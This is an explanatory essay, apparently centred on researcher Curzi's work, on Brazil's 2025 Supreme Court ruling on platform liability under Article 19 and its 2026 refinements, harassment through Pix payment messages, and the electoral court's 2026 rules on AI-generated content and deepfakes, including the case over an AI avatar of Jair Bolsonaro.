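The STF decided two cases together on 26 June 2025. In one, Facebook had left up a fake profile that used a woman's name to insult people, even after she complained. In the other, Orkut, a defunct social network, had refused to remove a community devoted to mocking a teacher. Both companies removed the content once a court ordered it, and argued that they therefore owed no compensation.

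By eight votes to three, the court held Article 19 partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. The court's own summary, STF's *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*, sets out the rules that apply until Congress passes new ones:

- For most crimes and unlawful acts, and for accounts reported as fake, a platform can be liable if it receives a notice and fails to remove the content.
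- For crimes against honour, such as defamation, it is still liable only if it disobeys a court order. Once a court has found a post offensive, however, social networks must remove identical copies on notice.
- For paid advertising, boosted posts and networks of bots, the court presumed liability even without a notice. A platform escapes by proving that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time.
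- For a closed list of grave crimes, platforms must act without waiting for a notice. The list includes terrorism, incitement to suicide, child sexual abuse, hate speech, crimes against women because of their sex, human trafficking and certain attacks on democracy.
- Email, closed video meetings and private messages stay under Article 19.

Liability for the grave crimes depends on "systemic failure", meaning that the company did not take adequate measures to prevent or remove such content. Measures are adequate if they provide the highest level of safety that current technology allows for that type of service. A single post does not amount to systemic failure, although the company can still be liable for that post if it ignores a notice about it. A network that never reviews reports of incitement to suicide, for example, has probably failed systemically.

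Most cases will fall between those two. In *From Shield to Scrutiny*, Massaro and Reis (2025) of InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre on law and technology, warned that one judge might find systemic failure in ten posts while another might demand hundreds. They also asked whether one person could claim compensation for a failure that affected millions.

Justices André Mendonça, Edson Fachin and Nunes Marques dissented. Mendonça argued that platforms are not responsible for how their users exercise free expression, according to the regional news site Itabira Online. Nunes Marques agreed with him that Article 19 is constitutional, according to the law firm Machado Meyer's *Brazilian Supreme Court changes platform liability regime*. The majority was divided about how far to go. Massaro and Reis recall that Justice Dias Toffoli first proposed to strike down Article 19 entirely and impose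 liability without fault for a wide range of content. They see the result as a middle ground.

### Where the court and ABCID differ

Both ABCID and the court rejected the old rule as a general shield against liability, required complaint channels and called on Congress to legislate. The court asked for more than ABCID did on procedure, including annual transparency reports, channels open to people without accounts and a legal representative in Brazil. European and German law already contained similar ideas, as ABCID pointed out, so the overlap doesn't show that the filing influenced the justices.

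The two texts also use "systemic" differently. ABCID uses it for a risk that comes from a platform's size, its connections and its users' dependence, while the court uses it for a failure in how a platform deals with certain crimes, which a small service can also commit. The ruling considers the type of service but does not scale duties by size. Massaro and Reis point out that blogs, forums and collaborative encyclopedias come under the same principles as the largest companies and are less able to pay for compliance. NIC.br, the body that manages Brazil's internet domain, asked the court to clarify whom it meant, because the ruling switched between "application providers" and "social network providers".

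The court did not go nearly as far as ABCID on recommendation. It presumed companies liable for content they are paid to promote, but not for content their ordinary feeds recommend. An unpaid post that the feed shows to a million people therefore falls under the same notice rule as one the feed does not recommend. Private messages on WhatsApp, ABCID's example of a service people cannot leave, stay under Article 19 because the Constitution protects their secrecy.

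The court's general rule is closer to Schreiber's than to ABCID's, since for most unlawful content a notice is now enough where a court order used to be required. But the court did not apply that rule to honour claims, which Schreiber's reading would have covered. The dentist therefore still has to win an order, with the delay that ABCID complained of, before the network owes her anything. Once she has one, she no longer needs a new order for each identical copy. Massaro and Reis welcomed the exception because most lawsuits that a Brazilian monitoring project classifies as harassment of journalists are based on honour claims.

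The ruling gives more reason to worry about over-removal. If a platform deletes a post as one of the listed grave crimes and a judge later restores it, the platform owes the author no compensation, so it can lose money by keeping a borderline post but not by deleting it. Barata (2025), in *Brazil Supreme Court Ruling Redefines Framework for Platform Liability*, was especially concerned about speech said to glorify a coup, because the offences are broad and the speech is political. Barata would keep protection from liability and have an independent regulator enforce separate duties on transparency, appeals and risk. That would achieve much of what ABCID wanted from diligence, with less pressure to delete individual posts, but it requires a capable regulator and a law, and Congress had shelved its main platform bill in 2024.

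Curzi does not appear to have published a reaction to the ruling, so it is unclear whether she considers it a success.

### The rules in 2026

Thirteen requests for clarification followed, and the court settled them on 17 June 2026. The most important change protects a platform that keeps a post up after receiving a notice, if it examined the post carefully and can show reasonable doubt about whether the post was unlawful. This partly answers the objection about over-removal. It also favours companies that can afford to document their decisions. Trench Rossi Watanabe's *Brazilian Supreme Court refines its decision on application providers’ liability* (2026) implies this by stressing the need to keep records.

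A platform that wrongly ignores a notice was previously only secondarily liable. It now shares full liability with the author, so the victim can claim the whole sum from either. For advertising and artificial distribution, the court replaced its presumption of liability with a presumption of fault that the company can rebut. The court also extended the exception for honour to cover civil wrongs as well as crimes.

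The justices disagreed about these compromises. *Proposta consolidada Ministro Dias Toffoli* records that Flávio Dino opposed the reasonable-doubt protection, and that Mendonça, Nunes Marques and Luiz Fux lost a vote on wording that would have limited the duty on grave crimes to clear cases. The court also added providers that do not interfere with the flow of communication to those Article 19 still covers. This fits ABCID's distinction between active and passive companies, but the court did not say how much ranking or moderation counts as interference.

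The rules apply from 5 August 2025 and cover older posts that remained online after that date. WILMap's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, an entry in a Stanford database of laws on online liability, notes that the statute's wording has not formally changed. Article 19 alone now gives a misleading idea of the law. Agência Brasil (2026) reported that the decision should guide pending cases across the country.

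Companies had 60 days from 18 June, until mid-August, to put the measures against grave crimes in place. Two federal decrees issued earlier in 2026 make the ANPD responsible for supervising the new duties. In its *Nota pública sobre os Decretos nos 12.975/2026 e 12.976/2026* (2026), the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) considered this consistent with the agency's existing role in protecting children online. Belli, Gaspar and Curzi doubted the agency's capacity in 2022, and the AI bill would give it still more to do.

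The court left out three details that justices had proposed: what a valid notice must contain, how obvious a grave crime must be before a platform has to act unprompted, and how many days it has to respond. Judges, the ANPD or Congress will have to supply them. Until then, a volunteer-run forum that receives a vague complaint can't know whether it counts as valid notice or how soon it must respond.

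## Content moderation, violence against women online and elections

Content moderation is how companies enforce rules on what users publish. A platform that considers a post harmful can delete it, add a warning or correction, recommend it to fewer people or restrict the account that posted it. Many companies let users appeal these decisions.

Suppose a city councillor in Niterói announces that she is running for Congress, and over one weekend four hundred accounts reply to her posts with insults. A few replies threaten her, and the platform can easily justify deleting those. Most are crude but probably lawful individually, and the damage comes from their number. Without deleting anything, the platform could show these replies only to people who follow the accounts that posted them, or stop newly created accounts from replying to her. But appeals hardly work for such measures, because people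 don't appeal decisions they haven't noticed.

A platform company writes its own moderation rules, decides who has broken them and hears the appeals. Curzi, Almeida and Zingales wrote about this private rule-making in a 2022 chapter on platform governance. The practical case for it is that courts couldn't handle the volume and platforms need rules against things that no law forbids, such as some kinds of spam. But users who dislike the rules can't vote to change them, and can't easily leave if their customers or voters are all on the platform. One compromise is to let companies keep their own rules while the law sets minimum procedures, such as giving reasons and allowing appeals. The STF's 2025 ruling and the 2026 election rules both moved in that direction.

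### Shared terms at a UN forum

Curzi has also worked on platform rules at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss internet policy. The forum can't pass binding rules. Between meetings, voluntary groups known as dynamic coalitions work on single subjects. Legislators and companies may adopt a coalition's recommendations but don't have to, and its publications don't become UN policy.

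The Dynamic Coalition on Platform Responsibility began in 2014 and issued recommendations on terms of service and human rights in 2015, years before Curzi started working on technology at FGV. She later co-coordinated the coalition and, with Belli and Zingales, edited its *Glossary of Platform Law and Policy Terms* (2021).

A glossary matters because loose wording causes trouble in this field. NIC.br, for example, queried the STF's use of two names for providers. Shared definitions help people who draft laws in different countries notice such problems, but they can't settle the underlying disputes. The definition of "platform" decides who bears the duties, so companies will fight over it.

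### Women who stop posting

Curzi's 2026 book, *Online Gender-Based Violence*, returns to the subject of her thesis on "techno-silencing". Silencing is a different harm from insult. If the councillor in Niterói stops posting about her campaign, her voters are harmed too, even if no single reply was serious enough for her to win damages.

A court that examines the four hundred replies one at a time may find only trivial wrongs, or none. A duty of diligence suits this kind of abuse better because it lets a judge or regulator ask what the company did about the pattern. Harm is still hard to prove, because people leave social networks for many reasons. The Norwegian surveys that ABCID cited in its court filing show a link between abuse and silence, but in a country very different from Brazil. They are a reason to take the harm seriously, but they can't show how much of it a particular platform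 caused.

### Threats for one centavo

Curzi's most concrete recent proposal concerns bank transfers. Pix, the instant payment system run by Brazil's Central Bank, lets the payer attach a short message, such as "August rent". Suppose a woman has blocked her former partner on her phone and on every social network, but he still knows her Pix key, which may be her phone number or email address. He can send her one centavo with a threat in the message field, as often as he likes, and her bank's app will notify her of each payment.

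The Central Bank acknowledged the problem in a report of 10 August 2026, which described offensive, intimidating and threatening messages, often sent with tiny transfers, according to Bahia Notícias' *BC discute medida para impedir ofensas e ameaças em mensagens*. The bank had set up a working group with payment institutions that year. Until then, each institution had decided for itself whether to act.

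According to the DTD Lab, Curzi argues that the Central Bank should act to stop such messages from being sent, including by tracking and blocking offensive terms. As in the ABCID filing, the idea is that whoever runs a system should reduce foreseeable harm without waiting for each victim to complain. Filtering is also easier to justify here than on a social network. A mistaken block does the payer little harm, because the payment can still go through without its message, and nobody depends on the Pix message field to take part in public debate.

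Filtering terms can still catch harmless messages and miss threats. A list that includes *matar*, "to kill", would catch a customer paying an exterminator to kill cockroaches. It would miss "I saw you at the bus stop", which may be the most frightening message the woman receives. Abusers can also replace letters with numbers until a word gets through.

Privacy is a harder problem because payment messages can reveal medical treatment, religious donations or union dues, and a filter has to scan all of them to find the abusive few. A bank could limit the intrusion by automating the scan and storing nothing, but then a woman being harassed might lose the record she needs to take to the police. It would be better to hide a blocked message from her and keep a copy she can request.

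On 26 November the Central Bank announced it would write rules on abusive messages in 2027. It plans educational campaigns and a banking app function that lets customers mask messages they receive, as Bahia Notícias' *BC prevê regras contra mensagens ofensivas no Pix e indicador de fraude* reported. Masking doesn't rely on a list of words, so it also covers the message about the bus stop. But the woman has to know about the function and turn it on, and the man can keep sending messages. She might also miss a threat she needed to see.

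Neither measure is enough alone. Another option would be to remove the message field from very small transfers. People who send one centavo to check that a transfer works would lose nothing. Abusers would have to spend more on each message, which would deter some of them, but not those who are determined and have money.

### The TSE's rules on synthetic media

Curzi studied elections before the current debate about AI, in a 2019 paper with Mariano on social media and the 2018 election in Rio. By 2026 the main question had changed from what content people shared to whether it was real. On 2 March the TSE unanimously updated its electoral advertising rules for October's general election through *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026).

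Anyone who uses AI to create or alter sounds or images in electoral advertising must say so clearly and name the technology. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish new AI-made content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even with a label. The aim is to prevent last-minute fakes that nobody has time to rebut. The ban also covers republishing, but only of "new" content, and the text leaves unclear whether a clip posted before the ban starts still counts as new when a supporter reposts it during the ban.

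A separate provision, Article 9-C, bans deepfakes used to help or harm a candidacy, even if the person depicted has agreed, as Jornal de Brasília's *Kassio reunirá ministros e pautará julgamento* (2026) explained. The rules therefore generally allow labelled AI content but forbid deepfakes, so someone has to decide what counts as a deepfake. Coura, Liz and Gomes, in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, argue that the distinction treats similar material inconsistently. Making a deepfake used to mean altering an existing video, but generative AI can now produce the same result from scratch.

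The resolution gives platforms several duties that bear on Curzi's work:

- They share liability if they don't immediately remove AI content that breaks the rules, copies of material that an electoral court has already ordered down, or political violence against women.
- They must act without a court order against political violence against women, incitement of crimes against democracy and unfounded attacks on the integrity of the voting system. They must tell the user why they removed the post and offer an appeal.
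- They may delete accounts on their own initiative only if the accounts are fake or automated. A judge who suspends any other account must say for how long.

These rules would help the councillor in Niterói only if the platform judges her case correctly. A 2021 law defines political violence against women as conduct intended to prevent, hinder or restrict their political rights. The platform would have to decide whether four hundred rude replies had that purpose or came from voters who dislike her. If it deletes a legitimate criticism, the person who posted it can ask a court to restore it but must show that it was lawful. The rules set decent procedures for moderation but still give a cautious company reason to remove too much.

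The TSE also barred AI providers' chatbots from recommending a candidate, even if a voter asks, and their tools from creating sexual images of candidates or advertising that amounts to political violence against women. Richter (2026), in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*, described the rule on sexual images as a ban on social media posts, but the rule's text places the duty on the AI provider. This is sensible because the provider can stop an image before anyone shares it, though the rule does nothing about software that someone runs on their own computer.

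If a complainant would find it too difficult to prove that a video is fake, the judge may shift the burden of proof. The person responsible for the video then has to show how and at what stages AI was used, and that the information in the video is true. In election cases, this eases the problem of proof that Belli, Gaspar and Curzi found in PL 21/2020.

Platforms must also file compliance plans with measurable indicators. The TSE, an electoral court, limited this duty to platforms with more than five million active users in Brazil, according to Souza (2026), in *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE*. ABCID had left such a threshold to legislators. According to the same newspaper page, the final version was looser than the draft and moved several decisions from the full court to its president, Kassio Nunes Marques.

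### Bolsonaro's avatar

In July the Liberal Party held a convention in São Paulo to make Senator Flávio Bolsonaro its candidate for president. His father, the former president Jair Bolsonaro, couldn't attend because he was serving a 27-year sentence for leading a coup attempt. The party instead showed an AI-generated version of him urging those present to open their arms to his son and saying that Brazil's future was "Flávio Bolsonaro presidente".

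A federation of left-wing parties led by President Lula's Workers' Party complained to the TSE that the video was early campaigning and broke the deepfake ban. Flávio Bolsonaro's lawyers replied that the video did not ask for votes and carried clear watermarks. They called it a "technological doll" and compared it to the masks and paper figures that campaigns have traditionally used, as Iago Mac Cord reported in an article printed beside Souza's.

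The video also raised a separate issue at the STF, where Justice Alexandre de Moraes oversees former president Jair Bolsonaro's sentence and had barred him from using social media, even through other people. Moraes wrote that Bolsonaro might have broken that order if he had approved the video, and that the video might be a deepfake if he hadn't. Bolsonaro's lawyers said that he had not authorised it and could not have done so while in isolation. His consent should have mattered less to the TSE, since Article 9-C applies with or without it.

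On 1 September the TSE rejected the complaint by four votes to three. Nunes Marques, who wrote the leading opinion, considered the convention a closed event even though it was broadcast on YouTube. He said that support "addressed to the members of the party" is not necessarily advertising aimed at voters, and that using AI at a convention does not in itself show intent to evade the law (Abrão, 2026, *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro*). Justices André Mendonça, Dias Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira agreed. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, Floriano de Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha dissented.

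The majority was reasonably concerned that ordinary party business would become illegal if streaming alone made every speech an advertisement. Parties have to choose candidates before the official campaign starts, and they often stream the event. But "closed" is a strange way to describe this event, because a party that puts a convention on YouTube wants voters to see it, and Moraes had described the video as widely shared on social networks.

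The court also set rules for later cases. To count as a deepfake, AI content must be realistic enough to pass for a real recording and intended to create, reproduce or alter the image, voice or statements of a living, dead or fictional person. The ban applies only to electoral advertising. When a party streams its convention, judges must look at the content, language, audience and context to decide whether a statement of support is advertising. These points come from Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026), which reports a 5–2 vote to limit the ban to advertising. AP's *Brazil’s electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026) instead says the 5–2 vote was on the definition of a deepfake.

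### Subjective criteria

Curzi called the judgment the TSE's first signal of how it would apply the rules. According to the DTD Lab, she warned that the criteria depend on subjective interpretation, which could create legal uncertainty and push more disputes into court. In its summary, the lab does not specify which criteria she meant, but they probably include realism and the boundaries of advertising.

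"First signal" is accurate for the 2026 election, but the court had already applied the deepfake ban to an earlier one. On 8 May, the TSE (2026) unanimously rejected an appeal by Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza in 2024, and treated the ban as "objective". According to reasoning the court set out that month, altering digital content for electoral purposes was enough to break the ban, whether or not anyone could prove that the content might mislead voters. In September the court asked whether the content could pass for real, which is close to asking whether it could mislead. That change makes Curzi's warning more persuasive.

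Suppose a candidate for governor posts a video in which a dead samba singer endorses her. The face moves a little stiffly, and there is a "made with AI" watermark in the corner. One judge may decide nobody would take it for a real recording, while another may think it looks convincing on a phone screen. Both would be applying the September test in good faith. Under the May reasoning, the candidate could have expected either judge to fine her.

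The older approach could punish even an obvious caricature that fooled no one, so the realism test leaves more room for satire. Courts often make a vague standard clearer by applying it to many cases, and Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported that the judgment could affect more than 50 election cases, some of them about videos that simulated political support. But the first round was on 4 October, only 33 days after the ruling, so campaigns had to decide what to post before the courts could clarify much.

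Electoral court decisions on deepfakes rose by 356 per cent in 2026, and researchers found 403 such decisions since 2020, according to Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026*. The increase fits Curzi's prediction but doesn't prove it, because AI video had also become cheaper and easier to make. A better test would be whether judges reach opposite results on similar videos now that they have to assess how realistic the videos are.
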